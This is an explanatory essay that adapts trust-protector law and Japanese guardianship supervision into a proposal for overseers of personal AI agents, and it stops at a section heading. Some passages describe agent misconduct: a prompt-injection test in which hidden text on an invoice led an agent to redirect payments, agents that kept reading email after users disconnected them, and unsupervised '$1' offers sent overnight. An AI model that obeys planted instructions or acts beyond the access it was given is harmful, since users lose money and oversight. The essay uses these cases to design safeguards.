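# Independent overseers for personal AI agents, modelled on trust protectors

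## What a trust protector does and what a personal AI agent does

A trust protector holds powers over a trust but is not the trustee, who manages the trust's property. Typically the protector can dismiss the trustee, block certain decisions or change some of the trust's terms, but otherwise leaves the trustee to run the trust. A personal AI agent is software that acts for one person across their accounts. It reads and sends email, makes bookings, buys things and in some cases pays bills. In both arrangements, someone hands over wide discretion in their own affairs and may not be watching when something goes wrong. It is not yet clear whether an office like the protector's could work beside an AI agent, who should hold that office and who would answer for its mistakes. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete proposal, so the parts of one have to come from trust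 law, related arrangements and the agents already on the market.

### The parties to a trust

Suppose Ruth, aged seventy-four, wants to use $200,000 of her savings to pay for her eleven-year-old grandson Sam's education. She transfers the money to Paul, an accountant, under a written document that limits what he may spend it on. Ruth is the settlor, the person who creates the trust and supplies the property. Sam is the beneficiary, and Paul is the trustee. Paul becomes the legal owner of the money and can invest it, sign for it and pay it out, but only for Sam's benefit. He owes Sam a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another person.

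The trust may run for ten years or more, and Ruth could die in the second year. Sam cannot read a set of accounts. A court can remove a bad trustee, but somebody has to notice the problem and sue. Ruth therefore names a fourth person, her friend Helen, as protector. Helen has the powers that Ruth writes into the trust document, but she does not own or invest the money.

Trust law developed over centuries on the assumption that whoever ran a trust would be its trustee, but settlors now increasingly give some of that power to outsiders like Helen (Morley and Sitkoff, *Making Directed Trusts Work*, 2018). Morley and Sitkoff, both law professors, led the drafting of the Uniform Directed Trust Act, a 2017 model statute for American states to adopt. Under the act, anyone who holds one of the powers it covers while not serving as trustee is a "trust director", whether Ruth calls that person a protector,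 an adviser or something else.

The removal power lets a protector dismiss the trustee and, usually, choose a successor. Alaska's statute lists removal among a protector's powers. If Paul stopped answering letters and failed to pay the school fees, Helen could replace him with a bank without a lawsuit.

A veto power lets a protector stop a decision before it takes effect. Ruth might require Paul to get Helen's consent for any loan. If he proposes to lend $50,000 to a friend's restaurant, Helen can refuse, and the money stays in the trust.

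A protector with an amendment power can change the trust's terms. Suppose Ruth allowed payments only for university and has since died, and Sam, now eighteen, wants to train as a boatbuilder. Helen can widen the terms to cover an apprenticeship, which Paul could not do on his own.

Morley and Sitkoff also list a less obvious power that matters for AI agents, the power to determine whether a settlor, trustee or beneficiary still has mental capacity. American states differ on whether a trust protector like Helen owes a fiduciary duty of her own.

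### Personal agents in late 2026

CNA's *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?* defines a personal agent as AI that takes actions for a person and sometimes completes tasks on its own initiative. A chatbot, by contrast, replies to requests. A personal agent becomes more useful with each account it can access, so providers (the companies that build, run and update these agents) always have a reason to ask for more access.

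Muse, from Meta, has the most users of any agent with a published count. It opened in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in Britain in November. Muse requests access to the user's email and calendar and, to work at full capacity, the address book, bank account and credit card, according to The Week's *Muse*. It runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud and keeps working on tasks after the user closes the app; Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) gives chasing a refund, lowering a bill and selling a car as examples. The user must approve every purchase but can grant standing permission for other tasks. A second program, which Meta calls the Sentinel, must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet.

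On Meta's third-quarter earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg claimed that Muse had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada, about a quarter of whom used it daily, as Asianet Newsable reported in *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. The analytics firm Sensor Tower similarly estimated 2.5 million daily users on 16 October, according to Infobae's *Muse, app de IA de Meta, superó los 10 millones de descargas* (2026). Sensor Tower also found that 23% of American users were still using the app after fourteen days, against 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok combined. The Week reported 11 million downloads in late November, but that figure may be old, since Sensor Tower had counted 10.9 million in the first forty days. Shopping is the most common use. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* reports from the call that more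 than a quarter of users had shopped through Muse, with an average purchase above $200. A Gartner analyst told Marketing Brew that it was too soon to say how widely consumers would take up shopping by agent.

OpenAI's Dots followed on 29 September. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and at launch could connect to over 4,000 apps, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. A dot with no assigned task does background research through the connected apps in a read-only mode, so it cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser. Dots first required a $100-a-month subscription, but on 2 December OpenAI opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices that an internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal, or finds that a television has dropped in price and starts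 a refund request once the user approves. No public count of Dots users seems to exist. ChatGPT as a whole has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), but only some of those subscribers will have switched a dot on.

Instinct, a startup's product, works through text messages and phone calls. It books tables, negotiates bills, cancels subscriptions and orders groceries, using its own phone line and computer. Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026) reports more than 100,000 users, but it is a weak source, so the figure is reliable only as an order of magnitude. Inc. Russia reported that Instinct can receive screenshots, keystrokes, audio and location, as well as email and calendar data.

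Grok Bot, made by SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), is geared more towards office work. Its Bots sign into the user's existing tools, work around the clock and return only when something needs approval, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026). It too has no public user count to compare with Muse's.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Most of the roles in Ruth's trust have a counterpart when someone uses a personal AI agent. The agent has Paul's role, spending and signing for someone else. The user's standing instructions, permissions, spending limits and saved memory serve as the trust document. Nobody has Helen's role, but a relative, a professional or another AI system could fill it as the agent's overseer.

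The three powers also carry over, and Muse's users already hold versions of all of them. A removal power over an agent is the power to suspend or replace it, including by cutting off its credentials. A user has a version of this power because she can disconnect a service or reset the agent entirely. She can veto a purchase when Muse shows it to her. She can also narrow a permission or edit what Muse remembers, which is a form of amendment power. But every control described in Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) belongs either to the user or to Meta's own software. An overseer would need some of the same controls, and rules about when he or she may use them.

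The comparison fits the user less well, because she fills both Ruth's role and Sam's, setting up the arrangement and benefiting from it. She can also normally dismiss the agent at any time without giving a reason, a power Sam does not have over Paul. The closest arrangement in trust law is the revocable trust, which the settlor can cancel whenever she likes. Morley and Sitkoff point out that their act excludes such a settlor's own powers from its rules so that she does not become a fiduciary by accident. For agents, this suggests an overseer whom a competent user can always overrule, and who therefore has less power than Helen.

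Dismissing an agent also takes more than one step. The Wall Street Journal columnist Nicole Nguyen, who tested Muse, Dots and Instinct, warned in the Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* that disconnecting email and calendar is not enough, because the user must also wipe the agent's memory. Instinct requires a separate request to delete stored data, and Inc. Russia relayed complaints from early testers that the agent kept processing email after they had disconnected Gmail. A removal power that covers only the connections would therefore leave much of the agent's stored data in place.

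A trustee is a legal person with his own money. If Paul carelessly loses the school fees, Sam can sue him, and that prospect keeps Paul careful. An AI agent has no assets and is not a legal person. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the media and technology lawyer Douglas J. Wood says that a user cannot pursue the agent itself and can only cut it off after the harm has happened. Users turn to the company instead. International Business Times' *AI Assistant Startup Instinct Rockets to $2.5 Billion Valuation in Weeks* reports that after Instinct booked a table with a steep cancellation fee for the investor Jason Yeh, he said he expected the company to cover the $200.

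Removal is therefore less effective as a check on an agent. Paul has fees and a reputation to lose, so Helen's power to remove him affects how he behaves even if she never uses it. An agent has no fees at stake. Replacing one Muse with a fresh Muse also doesn't bring in a new judgement, as replacing Paul with a bank would, because both Muses run on the same model. A real replacement means changing provider, and the new agent starts without the old one's memory and may not have access to the same shops. Nguyen noted that Amazon has blocked Muse, ChatGPT and Claude from buying on its site. In many cases an overseer would do better to narrow the agent's permissions than to dismiss it.

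The provider has no counterpart in Ruth's trust. It can change an agent's character overnight with an update, which nobody could do to Paul. SpaceXAI launched Grok Bot in August for work that users hand to it. By 2 November, when the company's site used the name SpaceXSI, the Bots could also recognise work that needed doing and offer to take it on, according to *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026). Dots went from some 4,000 apps in September to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services in December, though the two counts may not measure the same thing. An overseer who judged such an agent safe with a household's bills in the autumn would have been overseeing a different product by Christmas. She would need notice of such changes and the power to freeze the agent until she had looked at them, neither of which Helen needed.

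### When a third party adds something to the user's own control

An overseer adds little for a healthy, attentive user with a few errands a week, and it has drawbacks. Another person sees her correspondence, approvals take longer, and the overseer may abuse the position. It is simpler to keep the agent away from anything valuable. CNA reported that three Singapore government agencies recommended roughly this in November, advising users not to connect bank, government or health accounts and to learn how to revoke access. The advice is sound, but it rules out paying bills, which is why many people would want an agent. The case for an overseer therefore depends on situations in which the user's own control fails.

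Inattention is the most common of these. Agents work at night and under standing permissions, and one Los Angeles land seller woke to find that Muse had sent "$1" offers to a dozen prospective buyers. Muse keeps a full record of its actions, but the record protects users only if someone reads it. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who founded an AI security company, suggested to CBS News that users ask their agent for a plain-language summary of how it completed its tasks. That is easy to do, but the user then relies on the agent's account of its own conduct. A second person who read the original record each week would catch more, but only after the agent had acted. Only a veto over selected actions, such as messages that contain a price, would have stopped the "$1" offers.

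Illness makes a stronger case for an overseer. The user's main protection is her right to dismiss the agent, and she may become too ill to use it. If a stroke left her unable to respond, Muse would stop buying things because she has to approve each purchase, but tasks with standing permission could continue with nobody in charge. If she had dementia, she might approve everything. Both problems could occur even if the agent worked correctly. Trust drafters already deal with this by giving someone the power to determine a settlor's capacity. A user could likewise name someone, while she is well, to decide when she can no longer manage, and list the powers that would then pass to that person. Somebody who knows her and sees her often is better placed to make that decision than any company.

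Steering is harder to see. Lindsay Owens, a consumer protection expert, told CBS News that a shopper may not know whether an agent works for her or for a retailer, and noted that Walmart's assistant, Sparky, raised average basket sizes by almost 40% compared with ordinary browsing. This is limited evidence about personal agents, because Sparky is the shop's own agent and people with a long shopping list may be likelier to open it. Meta's business plan is more relevant. Asianet Newsable reported from the earnings call that businesses will pay Meta a fee on the transactions that Muse facilitates. This gives Meta a motive to favour shops that pay, though no evidence so far shows that Muse does. A user could hardly tell if it did, since she doesn't see the offers that the agent passed over. An organisation that compared the purchases of thousands of users might detect a bias that a relative checking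 her receipts would miss.

Outsiders can also steer an agent by planting instructions in material it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Heng Chuansong, a researcher at the security firm Cloudsine, told CNA about invoices that carry commands in white text on a white page. In his team's simulated bank, the agent obeyed the hidden text and redirected the money, although the system was not thought especially vulnerable. A human overseer, like the user, would see nothing wrong with such an invoice, so the useful check is to compare the payee's account with earlier payments.

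Some agents also do more than anyone can review. According to Business Today's *xAI Launches Grok Bot*, a Grok Bot user can appoint one Bot as "chief of staff" over several specialists, for the inbox, expenses or recruiting, and the Bots then message one another without going through the user. A friend with a veto could not keep up with those messages any better than the user could. A human overseer can set limits beforehand on amounts, payees or what may leave the inbox, and read a sample of the record afterwards, but software would have to check every action as it happens.

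## Trust protectors in statute and in court

Helen, the protector of Ruth's trust, can dismiss the accountant Paul, refuse a loan or widen the trust's terms. American law has no single answer on whether she must use these powers when Paul mismanages the money. An AI agent's overseer would face the same uncertainty. Trust statutes would not bind the overseer, because a user who hands her accounts to an agent does not create a trust. But the user and the overseer could borrow the statutes' terms for a written agreement, and the court cases show where such an agreement might fail.

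### What the uniform act requires

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2017) applies when a trust document gives a "power of direction" to someone other than a serving trustee. According to Morley and Sitkoff, this includes the power to veto a trustee's action in advance, to amend the trust, or to release a trustee from liability for past conduct. Helen's veto over loans and her power to change Sam's terms both qualify.

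She gets these powers from Ruth's document, since the act supplies almost none by default. Under South Dakota's statute, by contrast, if a settlor appoints an accountant only to value shares in a private company, the accountant becomes an "investment trust advisor" and by default can also direct the trustee to buy and sell. Morley and Sitkoff's committee wanted to avoid bundling powers in this way. An app could easily repeat the mistake with a preset "family manager" role that lets a daughter change the agent's spending limits as well as read its record.

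Under section 8, Helen has the same fiduciary duty and liability as a trustee "in a like position and under similar circumstances". Her duty therefore depends on the power she holds. If she can only veto loans, she is not responsible for Paul's choice of investments. But when Paul proposes to lend $50,000 to a friend's restaurant, she must consider the loan as carefully and loyally as a sole trustee would. She could breach that duty by agreeing without reading the papers or, because the section also covers the "nonexercise" of a power, by leaving a sensible request unanswered until it was too late. Ruth may reduce Helen's liability in the trust document, but only as far as she could reduce a trustee's.

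The act makes an exception for health professionals. If Ruth asks her doctor to decide whether she still has the capacity to manage her affairs, the doctor has no duty or liability under the act for that professional judgement, unless Ruth's document provides otherwise. Ordinary medical law presumably still applies. A user who wants a doctor to decide when her overseer's wider powers begin could copy the exception, since few doctors would accept a trustee's liability for one consultation.

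Suppose Ruth also lets Helen direct the investments, and Helen tells Paul to sell an index fund and buy government bonds. Under section 9, Paul must take reasonable action to comply, and he is not liable for doing so, even if the bonds lose money. Morley and Sitkoff explain that "reasonable" describes how Paul carries out the order, so he does not have to check that the order is wise. He must refuse only if obeying would amount to wilful misconduct, as it probably would if Helen told him to send Sam's school fees to her own bank account. If Paul has reasonable doubts about his duty, he can ask a court for instructions.

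An agent has no assets to cover even Paul's reduced liability, but its provider could build in a version of his duty to refuse. For example, the agent could reject any instruction from the overseer that would pay the overseer, and refer it to the user. An agent can't petition a court, so the agreement would have to name someone to settle doubtful cases.

The same section limits any power Ruth gives Helen to release Paul from liability. A release has no effect if Paul's breach involved wilful misconduct, if he obtained the release improperly or if Helen did not know the material facts. An overseer who taps "approve" under a one-line summary of the week's purchases doesn't know the material facts, so her approval should not prevent the user from bringing a claim against the provider.

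Section 10 requires Paul and Helen to share information, but only if it reasonably relates to the powers or duties of both. Paul would have to show Helen the restaurant's accounts before she ruled on the loan, but not Sam's medical bills, which have nothing to do with lending. The same limit is useful for an agent that reads a user's whole inbox. An overseer who can veto payments above $500 needs to see the payee, the amount and any earlier payments to the same account, but not the user's letters to her sister.

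Helen is also not liable for a breach that results from relying on information from Paul, unless she herself engages in wilful misconduct. This protection makes sense for a human trustee, whom she can question and Sam can sue, but it would work badly for an agent. If hidden text in an invoice had misled the agent, its summary might repeat the false account number, and an overseer who relied on the summary would escape liability. It would be safer to protect the overseer only when she relies on something the agent did not write, such as the bank's list of payments.

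Under section 11, unless Ruth provides otherwise, Helen and Paul have no duty to monitor each other, and Helen need not tell Ruth or Sam that she would have acted differently from Paul. Looking through the accounts one month does not oblige her to keep doing so. Together with section 8, this seems to mean that Helen must deal properly with a loan request that reaches her but need not search for loans that Paul made without asking.

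That default suits a trust better than an agent. Paul is personally liable for the parts of the job he keeps, so he has a reason to be careful even when nobody checks his work. A user appoints an overseer largely because nobody is reading the agent's record, and under the act's default the overseer could leave it unread all year. A user who wants it read every week would have to write that into the agreement.

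The remaining provisions mostly extend the ordinary rules for trustees to Helen. They cover how she accepts, resigns from or loses the post, who succeeds her, and her right to reasonable pay. Morley and Sitkoff recommend the act as a checklist even to lawyers in states that have not adopted it. Someone drafting an overseer's agreement could also use it as a checklist, though it has one important omission.

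### The missing duty to remove

Section 5 excludes a power to appoint or remove a trustee, which is the power people most readily associate with a protector. If Ruth gives Helen only this power, the act imposes no duty on Helen to use it, however badly Paul behaves. If Helen can also veto loans, the act covers the veto but still not the removal power. She might then owe Sam a trustee's duty of care when deciding on a $5,000 loan, but have no duty under the act to remove Paul for leaving the school fees unpaid.

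The exclusion does not release Helen from every duty. Morley and Sitkoff describe the act's exclusions as a way to preserve existing law, and section 4 keeps the common law in force wherever the act does not change it. A court would therefore turn to the state's other statutes, earlier cases and Ruth's wording. The statutes vary widely, and in Alaska and South Dakota a protector is not a fiduciary by default. *Who's the Boss?* (Ferges, Dibble and colleagues, 2023) lists as an uncertainty whether a settlor could arrange a trust so that neither the trustee nor the director is accountable.

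An agent's provider, user and overseer could end up in that position without planning it. The provider's terms might disclaim liability for purchases, while a separate screen invites the user's daughter to become overseer without mentioning any duties. The daughter could then switch the agent off, but it would be unclear whether she ever had a duty to do so.

There is also reason to expect more from the holder of a removal power over an agent. Dismissing Paul is a serious step because a new trustee has to replace him and learn the trust's affairs. But Helen could suspend an agent for an afternoon and then turn it back on. An agreement could therefore require her to suspend it after a serious warning and let her decide later whether to replace it.

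### McLean and the protector who did nothing

A dispute in Missouri's courts that ran from 2004 to 2013 involved a protector who had little more than the power to remove trustees. A car accident in 1996 left Robert McLean quadriplegic. His lawyer, Patrick Davis, referred him to another lawyer, J. Michael Ponder, who won him a large settlement. In March 1999, Robert's grandmother set up a trust for the money to supplement his government benefits, and chose Ponder as protector. Ponder could remove trustees, appoint new ones and choose his own successor, but he had no power to supervise the trustees or tell them what to do.

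The original trustees resigned within weeks, and Ponder replaced them with Davis, Davis's law firm and Daniel Rau. The new trustees had referred clients to Ponder over the years, and Ponder had shared the resulting fees with Davis and his firm, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust v. Ponder* (2013).

Robert's mother, Linda, became a trustee in 2002 and sued the earlier trustees and protectors two years later. She alleged that Robert and his lawyer had told Ponder in the summer of 2000 that the trustees were spending money improperly. She also alleged that Ponder had failed to monitor and report the spending, had failed to stop the trustees and had put their interests above Robert's. Her lawyers later claimed that the trust had shrunk from just over $1 million in August 1999 to about $180,000 in 2002.

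The trial court ruled for Ponder in 2005 without a trial. The Missouri Court of Appeals revived the claim in *Robert T. McLean v. Patrick Davis* (2009) because Ponder had not shown that the law required a judgment in his favour on every point. His statement of facts covered the accident, the settlement and his appointment, but not what he had known about the spending.

The judges also had to decide whether a protector owed any duty, which was a new question in Missouri. The state's statute did not define a protector's role, so the judges turned to the trust document, according to *Trust Protectors* (2009), a summary on the legal blog Estate-Tax Planning Musings. One clause gave Ponder his authority "in a fiduciary capacity" but excused him from liability for "any action taken in good faith". The judges held that the document's wording created a duty, and they left the trial court to decide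 how far it went.

In October 2011 the trial judge found that Ponder had no obligation to monitor the trustees. But the judge did not accept that a protector could "simply ignore" conduct that threatened the trust's purposes. If Ponder knew of such conduct, he might have had a duty to remove a trustee.

The case then failed for lack of proof that Ponder's inaction had cost the trust any money. After three days of trial, the judge ruled for Ponder without sending the case to the jury, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld that ruling in 2013. Linda McLean's own expert had testified that Ponder should have removed the trustees in December 1999, after they spent 22% of the trust's assets in one quarter. But they had spent that money before anyone asked Ponder to act, and no witness explained how new trustees could have recovered it or what they would have done differently afterwards. Her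 lawyers pointed to nearly $148,000 of spending on electronics, but the trustees had spent more than two-thirds of it by the end of 1999. They also cited $13,209.64 for household supplies but did not explain why the supplies were unnecessary in a quadriplegic man's home. The court decided the appeal on the lack of proof, so it did not rule on whether Ponder had breached a duty.

### When silence is a breach

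The only direct answer in the McLean litigation is therefore one trial judge's reading of one trust document. That reading carries little authority, even in Missouri, but its distinction between looking for problems and responding to them is workable.

Suppose Ruth also uses a personal agent to pay her household bills, and Helen, as its overseer, can suspend it. In March, Ruth's bank warns Helen that the agent has paid the same roofer three times. Helen does nothing until May, and by then the agent has sent the roofer another $6,000. Under the trial judge's reasoning, Helen had no duty to discover the first three payments, but the warning may have obliged her to act.

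Ruth would also find it easier to prove her loss than Linda McLean did. The bank's records show the date of every payment, and Helen could have prevented all the later ones by pausing the agent, so nobody would have to guess how a replacement would have behaved. Ruth would still have to subtract whatever she really owed for the roof.

A duty that depends on knowledge gives Helen a reason not to open the bank's messages, because she may then never know enough to be at fault. The uniform act removes part of this incentive, because a director who chooses to monitor does not have to continue. An agreement could remove more of it by treating Helen as having read a warning two days after it reaches her, whether or not she opens it.

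The user could instead require the overseer to monitor everything. This would protect a user who has become too ill to notice a problem herself. But it would also make a friend answerable for every message and purchase, including those the agent makes overnight, and a friend who understood the liability would probably refuse. A professional might accept it for a fee. For most relatives, a more realistic duty seems to be checking a sample of the record each week and responding promptly to a few kinds of warning, such as a payment to a new account.

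Silence has a different effect when the overseer holds a veto, and the user can choose that effect in advance. Helen's silence blocks a payment if the agent needs her consent, but lets it through if the agent may pay unless she objects. Requiring consent would have stopped the roofer's extra $6,000, but could let Ruth's home insurance lapse while Helen was on holiday. Ruth could require consent for new payees and let the agent pay established bills unless Helen objects.

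The clause in Ponder's trust excused him for "any action" taken in good faith, but it is unclear whether that included doing nothing. An overseer's agreement should cover inaction expressly, as the uniform act does.

Linda McLean also accused Ponder of disloyalty. He had appointed trustees who sent him business, and when he and Davis resigned in July 2001, he chose both the next protector and Davis's replacement. The 2013 appeal did not resolve that accusation either. Courts in London and New York have since examined closer ties between protectors and the people behind a trust.

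### Pugachev and the protector who kept control

Sergei Pugachev fled Russia for London after Mezhprom Bank collapsed in 2010. The bank and Russia's deposit insurance agency claimed that he had misappropriated about $95 million of the agency's support for the bank and put it into five New Zealand trusts, according to Mondaq's *The Purgative Effect of the Pugachev Judgment*. The named beneficiaries were Pugachev, his partner and their three young children. Pugachev had also supplied the assets and was the protector of all five trusts.

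As protector, Pugachev could replace the trustees with or without cause and direct sales of assets, according to Mondaq's *Illusory Trusts in the British Virgin Islands*. That article describes the companies that first served as trustees as independent, but *Is it a sham?*, by the London law firm Macfarlanes, describes the trustees as private trust companies, which wealthy families often use to run their own trusts. Macfarlanes calls Pugachev's powers unusually extensive but not unique.

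Mr Justice Birss ruled against Pugachev in the English High Court's *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank and Another v Sergei Viktorovich Pugachev and Others* (2017). His main reason was that Pugachev's powers as protector were purely personal and he could use them in his own selfish interests, according to Erskine Chambers' *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank v Pugachev & Ors* (2017). Because Pugachev could replace the trustees at will, and ignore his children's interests when he did so, he had never really given the property away. The trusts were in effect bare trusts, in which the trustee holds property for one owner.

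Birss would also have found the trusts to be shams if necessary, according to *'Trust-busting' after JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank v Pugachev & ors* (Akkouh and Lloyd, 2018). A sham is a document that the parties do not intend to follow. Macfarlanes notes that the New Zealand court had apparently regarded the trusts as genuine, but Birss thought that court had received incomplete and sometimes incorrect information.

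An overseer could take control of a personal agent in much the same way. Suppose Ruth makes her nephew the overseer, and the form he signs lets him replace the agent, add payees and rewrite its instructions as he likes. He can then spend her money, though to her bank he appears only to be supervising an agent that pays her bills. The bank can tell little about who is in control from the title of overseer, so it would need to know who can replace or reinstruct the agent and whether that person must act in Ruth's interests.

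One remedy is to state that the overseer holds every power as a fiduciary. *The Pugachev tale*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, suggests that drafters may now do this for protectors, to keep other courts from applying Birss's reasoning. The wording would give Ruth a claim against a nephew who used his powers for his own benefit, but it would not stop him from doing so. Birss's alternative finding suggests that a court may disregard fiduciary language that nobody meant to follow.

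Another remedy is to restrict who can hold the office. Under the Missouri Revised Statutes' *Powers to direct* (2021), a trust protector cannot be the settlor, a beneficiary or a serving trustee. The uniform act, by contrast, lets a beneficiary be a trust director, and exempts his powers only to the extent that they affect his own interest or that of a beneficiary he legally represents. If a man directed the sale of a house held in trust for him and his adult sister, he would therefore owe her a trustee's duties unless he legally represented her.

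Missouri's rule is probably too strict for an agent. Many users will want a son or daughter as overseer, and children who expect to inherit will gain whenever the agent spends less on the parent. If Ruth excluded everyone with an interest in her money, she might have no relatives left to ask. The uniform act's approach would let her appoint her nephew but bar him from approving payments to himself or changing the agent's instructions in his own favour.

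Pugachev's deeds also provided that he would automatically cease to be protector if he became "under a disability", which included facing creditors' claims. The named successor was his son Viktor, so control would have stayed in the family when creditors made claims. Ponder, too, could choose his own successor. Ruth should therefore name Helen's replacement herself while she still can, rather than leave the choice to Helen.

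A user does nothing wrong by controlling her own agent, just as a settlor may keep control of a trust she can revoke. The problem in Pugachev's case was that he presented the assets to creditors as belonging to a family trust while keeping control of them.

### Wyly and the protectors who passed on messages

A settlor can also keep control without holding any office in the trust. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the businessman Sam Wyly and the estate of his brother Charles. It accused the brothers of using trusts and companies in the Isle of Man to trade shares in four public companies, according to Tax Notes' *Court Orders Disgorgement of Taxes Avoided in Securities Fraud Case* (2014).

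The trustees were professional management companies. The protectors, who could replace them, were three close associates of the Wylys: the family's attorney, the chief financial officer of the family office and the chief financial officer of a Wyly company. According to a case summary by Bessemer Trust (2014), the brothers told the protectors what they wanted, the protectors passed the request to the trustees, and the trustees always complied.

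This arrangement mattered because an exception in American law can spare a settlor tax on a trust's income if independent trustees hold the relevant powers. Judge Shira Scheindlin refused to apply the exception, even though the trustees were outside companies, and found that the Wylys should have paid income tax on everything the trusts earned. The SEC had not brought a tax case, but she used the unpaid tax to measure the brothers' unlawful gains. Perkins Coie's *SEC Measures Unpaid Taxes to Achieve "Staggering" Disgorgement Award* (2014) reports that she ordered them to give up $187.7 million, before a recalculation of interest.

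Having three protectors did not make the trusts independent, because all three worked closely with the same family. The uniform act's default rule that joint directors decide by majority would not have helped. The power to remove trustees may also have weakened the trustees' independence, since a company that refused a request risked losing the business to a more compliant one.

An agent has no business to lose, but it might comply even more readily than the trustees did. If it accepts instructions from Helen's account, it cannot easily tell whether a decision was her own or was prompted by someone else, such as a relative who wants a loan from Ruth or a salesman for the provider's preferred insurer. The agent's record would show only that Helen had authorised the change. An agreement could require her to note who asked for each change and why. She could still lie, but she could no longer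 pass on other people's requests without comment and later claim that she had used her own judgement.

If Helen has approved all 400 requests the agent sent her, the agent may be well behaved, or she may approve everything. The user could test for this by occasionally slipping in a request she ought to refuse, such as a payment to an account with one digit changed.

What Helen should do is less clear when the requests come from Ruth herself. If Ruth is competent, Helen can properly pass on her wishes, because Ruth can overrule Helen anyway. But this is dangerous when others treat Helen's approval as an independent check. For example, a bank might raise Ruth's payment limit because a second person approves each large transfer. If a fraudster then persuades Ruth to send $30,000, and Helen approves the transfer because Ruth asked her to, the second approval has made the fraud easier. Helen could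 avoid this by telling the bank in advance whether she assesses the transfers or merely confirms that Ruth wants them.

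## Supervisors of people who hold a power of attorney

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another to act in her name. Lawyers call the holder her attorney, though he need not be a lawyer. Depending on the wording, he can pay her bills, run her bank account or sell her house. Unlike a trustee, he does not own the property he manages. The principal can dismiss him whenever she likes while she is well. Many countries also recognise a durable power, which people usually sign because it continues after the principal loses the capacity to manage her own affairs.

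A power of attorney is closer to a personal agent's position than a trust is. Whether Ruth lets her daughter Anna or an agent pay the bills, the money stays in Ruth's account and Ruth can end the arrangement herself. If she develops dementia, she loses that ability. Japan, Germany and New York each provide for an overseer at that point. Japan requires one, German courts appoint one when they see cause for concern, and New York leaves the choice to the principal.

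### Japan's compulsory supervisor

Under Japan's 1999 Act on the Voluntary Guardianship Contract, Ruth would sign a contract with Anna while still well. A notary must draw it up, and it goes on an official register. Once Ruth's judgement has declined, Ruth, her husband, a cousin or closer relative, or Anna herself can ask the family court to appoint a supervisor. Ruth must consent if somebody else applies, unless she can no longer express her wishes. Anna becomes Ruth's guardian, with power to act for her, only when the court has appointed the supervisor.

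Article 5 bars the guardian's spouse, siblings and lineal blood relatives (parents, grandparents, children and grandchildren) from serving as supervisor. Anna's husband and brother therefore could not supervise her, but Ruth's sister could, because she is Anna's aunt and the article does not bar aunts. It does not bar friends or business partners either, and it would not have excluded Ponder, the protector in the McLean case, who shared fees with the trustees he appointed. The stronger safeguard is that the court, rather than Anna, chooses the supervisor.

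The supervisor oversees Anna's work and reports on it regularly to the court. In an emergency, the supervisor can act for Ruth within the limits of Anna's authority. She also represents Ruth whenever Anna's interests conflict with Ruth's, as they would if Anna wanted to buy Ruth's house. She can demand a report from Anna or inspect Ruth's finances at any time, and the court can order her to do so. Under the act, she owes the duty of care that the Civil Code imposes on people who manage someone else's affairs. A supervisor who did not read the accounts all year would risk breaching that duty, whereas a trust director under the American uniform act has no default duty to monitor.

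The supervisor cannot dismiss Anna herself, but she can ask the court to, as can Ruth, Ruth's relatives or a public prosecutor. The court may agree if Anna has acted unlawfully, committed grave misconduct or otherwise proved unfit. It can also dismiss the supervisor. Before the guardianship begins, either Ruth or Anna can cancel the contract with a notarised document, but afterwards they need legitimate grounds and the court's permission.

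Dismissing a guardian does not automatically take effect against everyone who deals with them. Under article 11, if nobody registers the end of Anna's authority, Ruth cannot rely on it against a bank that dealt with Anna in good faith. An overseer who dismisses an AI agent must similarly make the dismissal effective with third parties, because any shop or service that still accepts the agent's credentials may keep taking its orders.

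The act gives the supervisor no general veto over the guardian's decisions. Japan does have such a check in statutory guardianship, where a court chooses the guardian after a person has lost capacity. The guardian can keep enough money for everyday payments in an ordinary account and put the rest in a trust or special deposit, from which nobody can withdraw without the court's written instruction. The Supreme Court of Japan's report on guardianship support trusts (2026) notes that neither product is open to people in voluntary guardianship. A user could copy the idea without a court by giving her agent one account holding a month's spending and requiring the overseer's consent to any top-up.

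### What the supervisor costs

Starting a voluntary guardianship is cheap. The Japanese health ministry's *Current State of the Adult Guardianship System* (2026) lists a court fee of 800 yen, a registration fee of 1,400 yen and 3,000 to 5,000 yen for postage. The supervisor's fee is the larger expense because it continues for as long as the guardianship does. The principal pays it, and a judge sets the amount case by case. In March 2026 the Supreme Court published figures on what judges award to guardians, to make the sums more predictable, but did not include supervisors.

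In 2013 the Tokyo Family Court's guidance put a supervisor's ordinary fee at 10,000 to 20,000 yen a month where the principal had up to 50 million yen, and at 25,000 to 30,000 yen above that. The guidance is old and judges need not follow it, so it gives only a rough idea of current fees. At 150 yen to the dollar, the lower band is about $67 to $133 a month. A human overseer paid at the top of that band would cost more than OpenAI first charged for Dots.

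The fee looks worse to a family whose guardian is unpaid, because they would be paying a stranger to check work that a daughter, for example, does for free. In a survey for the Japanese justice ministry's *Promoting the Use of Voluntary Guardianship* (2026), about 54% of respondents said that their contract provided no pay for the guardian. The same is likely to be true of AI agents, because a person needs time to review a week's emails and payments carefully, even if the agent itself costs little.

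### Contracts that never take effect

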